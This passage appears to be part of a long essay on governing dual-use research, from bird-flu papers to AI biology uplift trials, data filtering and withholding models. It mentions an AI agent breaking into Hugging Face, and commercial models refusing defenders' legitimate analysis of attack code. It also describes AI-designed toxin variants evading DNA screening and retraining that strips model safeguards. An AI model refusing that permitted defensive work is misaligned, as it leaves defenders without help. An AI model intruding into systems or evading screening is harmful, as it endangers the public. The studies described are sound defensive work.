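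Critics objected to who attended the meeting. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, the 153 participants came by invitation only. Apart from 16 journalists and four lawyers, all were scientists, and nobody represented ethics, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors genetically modified organisms, says the meeting took place behind closed doors. That is a little unfair, since journalists attended, but the public could only read about the decision afterwards. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they were making public policy in private.

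When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review it. After months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones. The panel reached nearly the same answer as the experts, which suggests that the experts had not been reckless and that they could have included the public in their decisions without much harm beyond a delay.

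The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar are still in force, but NIH wants to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules that would cover all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.

### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. NIH had funded both studies. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

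The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use biology, reviewed both papers. In December it recommended that the journals print the main findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board later explained in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that nobody had known until then whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and that health agencies needed to know it could. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard in the findings but tried to remove the data hazard in the details.

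The board had no power to enforce its advice. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend on whether the government had a plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted until January 2013.

The World Health Organization then brought 22 people together in Geneva in February. Most were flu scientists or health officials, and both lead authors took part. The group favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. According to MDedge, the American board moved to the same position a few weeks later.

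The board met again on March 29 and 30. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and clarified their findings, including how dangerous the altered viruses were to ferrets. The members also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

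The two sides had read the same paper and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 members in favour | The 6 members against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the altered virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Not as written | Yes |
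| Would it help health agencies? | It might improve monitoring and vaccine planning | Not soon, and it might distract them from the mutations that matter in nature |

The majority didn't think everything should be public. They wrote that they would have had to reconsider if the paper had shown how to make a virus both highly dangerous and airborne. The disagreement was therefore mainly about the facts, and more expertise did not settle it. Both sides could be partly right about the benefits. Health agencies now look for worrying mutations when they assess new strains, but it is hard to show that either paper has prevented an outbreak.

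The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Flu monitoring depends on countries where the virus circulates sharing samples with foreign laboratories, and they might stop if they thought the United States was withholding findings that could protect them. A panel of American security experts could easily have missed this risk of secrecy.

One of the board's members, Michael Osterholm, opposed publishing Fouchier's paper and complained to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He said that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the result, and that some of the experts had an interest in seeing the work continue. NIH rejected the charge, but it had funded both studies, and its director decided whether to accept the board's advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, calls the board independent, which may well have been true of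 its members but was not true of the people who arranged their evidence.

Dutch officials told Fouchier that he still needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because they treated it as technology under European export controls. He first said he would send it anyway, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper.

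### Why redaction failed

In its first plan, the board assumed that someone would send the withheld details to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody had worked out who would hold the details, who would qualify or who would decide. In March the whole board, including the six dissenters, agreed that there was a "critical need for a mechanism" to share sensitive findings, and warned that many of the obstacles were legal.

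One such obstacle was export law. American rules exempted published research, but a withheld section was unpublished, so sending it to a flu laboratory in Asia might require a licence. The 1985 directive on university research gave the government no option between classifying the details and allowing their publication. Classification would have kept them from almost all foreign scientists, who were the most likely to encounter the virus first.

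The list of recipients would also have been long. The WHO's flu network includes laboratories in more than 100 countries, among them several that the United States distrusts. Excluding those countries would weaken monitoring in places where a pandemic might start, but if the gatekeeper included them, the details would not stay secret for long. If we again assume that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among 200 recipients is about 87%.

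Redaction also came too late. Fouchier had announced his result months earlier, reviewers and colleagues had seen the drafts, and any skilled flu researcher knew that the experiment could succeed. The board concluded that scientists and funders should identify dual-use problems early in the research, before anyone has written a manuscript.

### A toxin withheld and a virus published

The board's proposal failed before anyone could test whether withholding details would have made people safer. The botulinum case is a better test because Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of California's health department did withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, pending a treatment. They published their report in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in October 2013, after consulting federal agencies. Botulinum toxin paralyses its victims and is among the most poisonous substances known, so a form that no antitoxin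 could treat would have been alarming.

In June 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that the standard antitoxin against one of them, type A, neutralised it. The secrecy was meant to end once there was a treatment, and nobody had known that one had existed from the start.

The researchers' caution was understandable, because the evidence they had in 2013 suggested that publication was dangerous and that a delay would do little harm. But the sequence could have given other experts an early hint that the toxin resembled type A, so withholding it also made the error harder to catch. For about 20 months, doctors and emergency planners had reason to believe that they could not treat poisoning by this toxin, though no one is known to have died as a result.

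A team at the University of Alberta led by David Evans rebuilt the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published the results. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and scientists believe it no longer exists in nature. Tonix, a drug company that wanted to develop the virus as a vaccine, funded the work. Critics feared that the same general approach would help someone bring back smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. Most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox.

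*Science* declined the paper because its editors thought the new biological knowledge did not justify the burden of handling the dual-use concerns. *Nature Communications* also declined it. *PLOS ONE* sent it to its own committee on dual-use research, which agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018. An author who can try one journal after another needs only one acceptance, so the unilateralist's curse applies to editors as well as researchers.

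Evans argued that scientists had known for years that such a synthesis was possible, and that hiding the fact would only leave governments unprepared. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, replied that the benefits were slight, since safer smallpox vaccines already existed and the market for another was doubtful. Koblentz's argument is stronger. A detailed account of a synthesis is more useful to an attacker than the knowledge that one should be possible, and the need to warn governments supports an announcement more than a full paper. However, the news had been public since mid-2017, so by the time the editors saw the manuscript they could withhold only the details.

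These two decisions are difficult to compare. Laboratory tests exposed the mistake about the toxin within two years, but only a smallpox outbreak would prove that publishing the horsepox paper was a mistake. The absence of an outbreak so far is weak evidence that publication was safe, because the paper will remain available indefinitely.

### American rules after the dispute

The United States issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on March 29, 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the bird flu papers. The policy applied to federally funded work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014 the government added duties for universities and, later that year, stopped funding some flu and coronavirus experiments. It resumed funding them in 2017 under a special review.

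In May 2024, a new policy merged the two systems and covered more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had disliked. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects it reviewed.

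Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 rules, which were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the rules within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for experiments that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The deadline passed that September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

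The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. Instead of listing pathogens, the United States Government now defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, such as making any disease-causing agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, when the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard. Work that meets the definition gets no federal money. Work that only has the potential to meet it goes to a single independent review body, which must confirm that the work does not meet the definition. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood".

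A definition based on outcomes can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but it leaves scientists unsure what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who liked the clarity of the 2024 version, as saying the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight but objects to how broad the categories are.

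The penalties give scientists good reason to avoid even borderline work. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year could therefore lose $5 million. If a project is worth $200,000 to that laboratory, any chance of the full penalty above 4% makes it sensible to drop the project.

The suspension has already affected work that few people would call dangerous. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, about 40 projects stopped in 2025, and roughly half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that paused projects must wait until the agency issues its own requirements and the review body exists. The policy set deadlines of October 18 for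 the body and November 17 for guidance to universities, though another passage gives departments until January 2027. American researchers can't yet fully apply the new rules, and the previous ones have been withdrawn.

The policy provides better accountability than the 2012 arrangement in some ways. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. But the White House has the final say over every agency's plan for applying the rules, and the policy doesn't describe any way for scientists to appeal if the body rejects their projects.

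Most of the policy concerns which experiments to fund. On publication, it only suggests that journals consider stricter review for worrying papers. It would not have stopped the horsepox work either, because a private company paid for it and a Canadian university carried it out. The policy also exempts research done purely on computers, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government distrusts.

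### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many molecules in living things differ from their mirror images, as a left glove differs from a right one. All known life uses the same versions, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise these bacteria and that few natural enemies could eat them, so they might spread through people, animals and crops. They thought making one would take at least a decade, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

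"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" appeared with a technical report of about 300 pages, despite the risk of giving someone the idea. Secrecy would have been a poor choice because laboratories in several countries were already working on steps that could lead to a mirror cell, and their funders could not avoid a danger they had never heard of. Building one was still years away, so a public warning also gave the cautious majority time to act. A government has little military reason to want a weapon that would threaten its own population. Someone who wants to kill everyone might still want one, but would need a large and skilled team to build it.

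Some authors, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to make mirror cells but gave up that goal. This is the most encouraging example of experts policing their field since Asilomar, and they did it before anyone had a result to defend. The 2026 American policy now counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Scientists remain divided about a ban. Chemists who make mirror-image molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs, worry that loosely written rules would stop their work too.

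### Who may see Microsoft's protein data

In 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of toxins that DNA-order screening software often missed. They tested this entirely on computers. The finding was dangerous but also urgently useful to defenders. Before publishing it, the team told the screening companies and worked with them on a fix, much as in coordinated disclosure. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

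Other scientists needed the data to check these claims and build better screening, but the same data could help an attacker. *Science* agreed to publish the paper with the sensitive material held elsewhere, in tiers based on hazard. Applicants for access must say who they are, where they work and why they want the data. Approved applicants sign an agreement that limits how they can use it. The scheme also allows material to be released later if it stops being dangerous.

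The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, uses expert reviewers to decide who gets access. Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme, so the company does not approve the people who want to check its work. A company, a journal and a charity, rather than a government, set up the mechanism that the American board said was missing in 2012.

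IBBIS has a tie to the paper, because one of the paper's authors worked there. It also answers to no electorate, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the refusal was a mistake without seeing the data. These problems are smaller than they would have been for bird flu. The people who most need Microsoft's data are the relatively few specialists who build screening tools, and many of them already knew each other. Fouchier's details mattered to public health laboratories worldwide, including some in countries that a gatekeeper in Geneva or Washington might have been reluctant to approve.

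## How much danger access to information adds

The biologists who argued over the bird flu papers disagreed partly about how much a reader could do with them. Instructions for making a weapon add little danger if attackers already have them or couldn't follow them. Since 2024 several groups have tried to measure this added danger rather than guess at it, mostly by studying AI models that answer questions about biology.

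Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight AI models, meaning the danger they add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. For each kind of misuse, they ask six questions:

1. Who might do it, how, and with what resources?
2. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
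3. What protects people from it now?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to it?
5. How easily could defenders adapt?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six of them incomplete. They point out that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though that doesn't make the studies wrong.

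The added danger depends on the kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. Forgers had long used Photoshop, but open models let people with little skill make such images on their own computers, where no company can stop them. For software that searches for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because hackers already had automatic tools and defenders could use AI too. They made that judgment in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

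Estimates of added danger also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses marginal risk to justify publishing the weights of the company's first model, Beam. The company compared Beam with 12 other open models on a written test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, but four others scored at least 60%, and all 13 beat the 31% that the test's makers give as a reference point for expert biologists. Reflection AI concluded that Beam adds no material danger to what was already available. That may well be right, but the same comparison could have justified releasing any of the other leading models.

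If each new open model made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, the chance of success would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. A developer who compared a new model only with its predecessor would see just a small increase each time. Comparing each model with the internet alone would reveal the total, but it would also attribute danger from earlier models to the latest developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any such baseline. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its safeguards.

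### Skills that documents don't teach

Attackers face some barriers that information doesn't remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the right instructions, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 1% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. The chance of managing all three is nine in 10,000. Perfect instructions would raise it only to ten in 10,000. But a tutor who raised the chance of doing the laboratory work correctly to 5% would raise the overall chance to 45 in 10,000.

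Laboratory work is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge. A beginner may read that cells should look healthy but be unable to tell whether they do. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a lack of such skills and of the organisation needed to share them has held back makers of biological weapons more than a lack of facts has.

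The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. When it set up production of an anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures and experienced colleagues but still needed several years to get it working. The programme's secrecy made this harder by keeping scientists at one institute from learning what those at another had worked out.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it produced in and around Tokyo, but as far as is known this killed no one. It had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

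These cases show that documents and money may not be enough, much as Soviet bomb designers still needed years of industrial work despite having stolen plans. But there have been few such attempts, and the Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons. The cult's failures had several causes, so nobody can say how much a good tutor would have helped. Neither group had an AI model to help diagnose failed experiments from photographs.

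The same help from an AI model benefits some attackers more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that lone attackers mainly gain information and advice, and still struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills to act on the advice. Laboratory insiders already have access and may be able to avoid the laboratory's checks, so safeguards on an AI model do less to stop them. States gain the least in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more when a state already has specialists and advanced equipment.

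Automation could also weaken the barrier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* judges that human scientists are still better than AI systems at tacit experimental understanding. But an attacker with access to a robotic laboratory might need less of this understanding.

### Trials with novices

Uplift is the measured improvement in someone's ability to do a task when given a tool or information. Few researchers have tried to measure it in real laboratories. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done laboratory biology, to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger eight-week trial. Their volunteers, mostly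 undergraduates, used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

Other trials involved only computer work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had people with little or no relevant education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Reflection AI gave people with no scientific education five hours to plan how to recreate a virus that once caused a pandemic.

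| Trial | People | Comparison | Result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (laboratory) | 10 | AI and internet, or internet only | After two attempts, 4 of 5 succeeded with AI and 3 of 5 without | Too few people, and experts helped those who got stuck |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory) | 153 | AI and internet, or internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without | Very few people finished in either group |
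| *LLM Novice Uplift* (computer) | 57 | AI and internet, or internet only | About 17% accuracy with AI and 5% without | No laboratory work |
| Gupta and colleagues (written plans) | 527 | AI, or internet only | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Nobody carried out a plan |
| Reflection AI (written plans) | 20 | Beam, or the open model Kimi K3 | Median score of zero in both groups | No group worked without AI |

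AI helped novices far more at a computer than in a laboratory. With AI, they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy was about three and a half times. But the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Written tests are therefore a better measure of what a model knows than of what a beginner can do with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing written and laboratory results directly.

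Hong and colleagues' result leaves open the possibility that AI helped in the laboratory. They planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, but only nine of the 153 finished. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that AI helped modestly, but it could have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

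The volunteers' experience fits the idea that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a procedure should look. Between weeks two and eight, volunteers with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their trial, an early version of their AI assistant repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

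Gupta and colleagues counted AI as providing uplift only if it improved at least one part of the plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Such a strict standard prevents false alarms but can miss smaller gains. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model, and repeated tests no longer showed uplift above the threshold. Anthropic's trials in 2025 were much smaller but showed notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

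Averages can also hide the most capable people, who matter most if a single attacker can cause a catastrophe. In Reflection AI's trial, eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, but one scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. The company concluded that neither model it tested gives novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't have measured uplift because everyone in it had an AI model. A small trial can also miss the most capable people entirely. If one novice in 100 has an unusual gift for this work, a group of ten has a 90% chance of including none.

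The trials also tested older models than people use now. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. In the computer trial, the mid-2025 models, which were mostly closed, averaged 41% on the pathogen test when working alone. By November 2026, every open model that Reflection AI tried scored at least 48% on a recent version of the test. Better test answers might still not help people much in the laboratory, as in 2025, but the 2025 laboratory results don't establish an upper limit on how much newer models could help.

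### How secrecy limits the evidence

Safety and secrecy make these trials hard to check. No one could let Amazon's participants carry out their plans, so the experts could only estimate whether the plans would work. The experts who wrote the scoring guide for Reflection AI's trial left out several key steps to keep the guide from becoming an information hazard. A participant's score therefore doesn't cover everything that success would require, and outsiders can't judge how much the omissions matter.

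Hong and colleagues published far more detail, partly because their virus was harmless. Even so, an advisory board that included national security experts assessed the risks of publication and had to authorise it. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

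Gupta and colleagues mention the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments. Governments can act on a possible danger before the evidence is good, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Secrecy makes this dilemma worse because researchers have most reason to withhold their most alarming results, so published trials may understate the danger. But secrecy also lets a company or an agency hint at frightening private results that nobody else can examine.

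Readers need to know how many people took part, what the comparison group used and what the researchers had decided to count as uplift, even when the plans and the full scoring guide have to stay secret. None of these facts would help an attacker much, yet Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no AI developer's report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

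A developer can try to reduce the marginal risk of an open model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. More commonly, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, and such protections have usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining.

The researchers used software to flag documents containing several terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the more specialised data used at the end. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those that seemed harmless, which reduced the loss there to about 5%. The filtering required less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

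O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some with the documents the filter had flagged and some without. They tested the models on questions that were related to biological weapons but safe to publish. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the models trained without the flagged documents did no better than chance. These models showed no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

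Teaching the filtered models false information about biological threats did not add protection, though the researchers had expected it to. It often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the information that way could read it themselves, so the model might add little. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so for a long technical paper that a beginner needs help to understand. None of the defences they tested withstood every combination of attacks. Their models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with Beam's 501 billion, and a larger model might infer some of what its developers filtered out.

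The filter also makes the model less useful to a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company behind a closed model could give trusted users a separate library of the missing documents. This would preserve the benefit, but somebody would again have to decide whom to trust.

Filtering gives developers control over what information a model provides, and users may not realise that anything is missing. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and their filtering code, so anyone can examine what they removed. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Reflection AI removed pornography and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for specific harms later.

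### Who gains when a model becomes public

A company that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) represents this mathematically by giving each group a yearly rate at which its members find a substitute, for example by stealing a model, building one or downloading a competitor's. If the rate is λ, the chance that a member still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so if it is equally useful to each group, e^(−λt) is also the fraction of the model's capability that publication adds per member, on average, at time t.

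Commey's main example uses a rate of 0.95 per year for skilled adversaries, which means an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, which means about 17 months. The table shows what these rates imply after one year. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Group | Yearly rate | Has a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
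|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Almost zero | Almost none | Almost 1 |

Publication helps defenders more than skilled adversaries in this example, because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, but it helps casual misusers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and what they do with the model. A society might accept more spam in return for better defences if spam is all that casual misusers can produce, but it would be much less willing to accept the risk if they could kill thousands.

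Other assumptions can reverse the ranking of the first two groups. If the adversaries' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, publication adds 0.82 of a unit to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. The result can also change if the model is more useful for attack than for defence.

Withholding information can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran themselves. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, and the case doesn't show that publishing more models would have prevented the break-in.

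Defender-first access is a compromise that gives selected defenders a model for a limited time before everyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies a similar idea to software security. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders do this at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate λ, and early access lasts τ years, the chance that defenders succeed is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

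With a deployment rate of 2.5 (about five months on average) and an adversary rate of 0.95, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. With a deployment rate of 0.5 (two years on average) and an adversary rate of 4 (three months), it works only about 11% of the time. Removing the time limit would raise these chances only to 72% and just over 11%, because defenders would still have to install fixes before adversaries find a substitute. Helping defenders install fixes faster would do more than lengthening the window.

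Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best most often, in 44% of them. These shares depend heavily on which inputs Commey allowed, so the 44% is not the probability that openness is the right policy. Controlled access, for example, came out best in 8% of combinations when the input ranges were narrow and 32% when they were wide.

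The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how long a substitute takes to appear. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Commey cites, estimated in July 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Its previous estimate, from evaluations in 2025, was six to ten months. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, used general benchmark scores to put the best open model about three months behind and the best American open model about six. The October and December estimates measure different abilities, so the lower December figure doesn't prove that the gap had shrunk.

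Suppose adversaries can get a substitute only by waiting for an open model to catch up, and defenders deploy at the faster of Commey's two rates. Defenders then finish first 46% of the time if the wait is three months, and 74% of the time if it is six and a half months. A few months can therefore help defenders who are ready to use them, but that is little time for a vaccine or for repairs to equipment that owners rarely update.

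The delay for any particular attacker could be shorter or longer than these gaps. A spy might steal the closed model on its first day. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, so a company that keeps a stronger model to itself may have a longer lead. A new open model also reaches defenders and adversaries on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. Not everyone who can download a model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so many small hospitals and most lone attackers would be unable to run it unless they rented the computing power.

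## Who has controlled access to the most capable AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure withholding the model was right. It knew that others could rebuild GPT-2, and it hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first, while people discussed what AI researchers should publish.

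Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, even if this model was not especially risky.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. None of them had yet published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. But by November, other developers had released larger models.

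When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding covered only the smaller versions and other people's copies, since the full model had just come out. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had already retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish. The May version scored 6.07, so a comparison with it would have been less reassuring.

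The delay gave researchers nine months to study the model, but they didn't find a reliable defence. OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay by telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, approved of the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

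### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark and Dario Amodei, who both signed the GPT-2 announcement, went on to co-found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic withheld a model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview, with much more concrete evidence of danger than OpenAI had had. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

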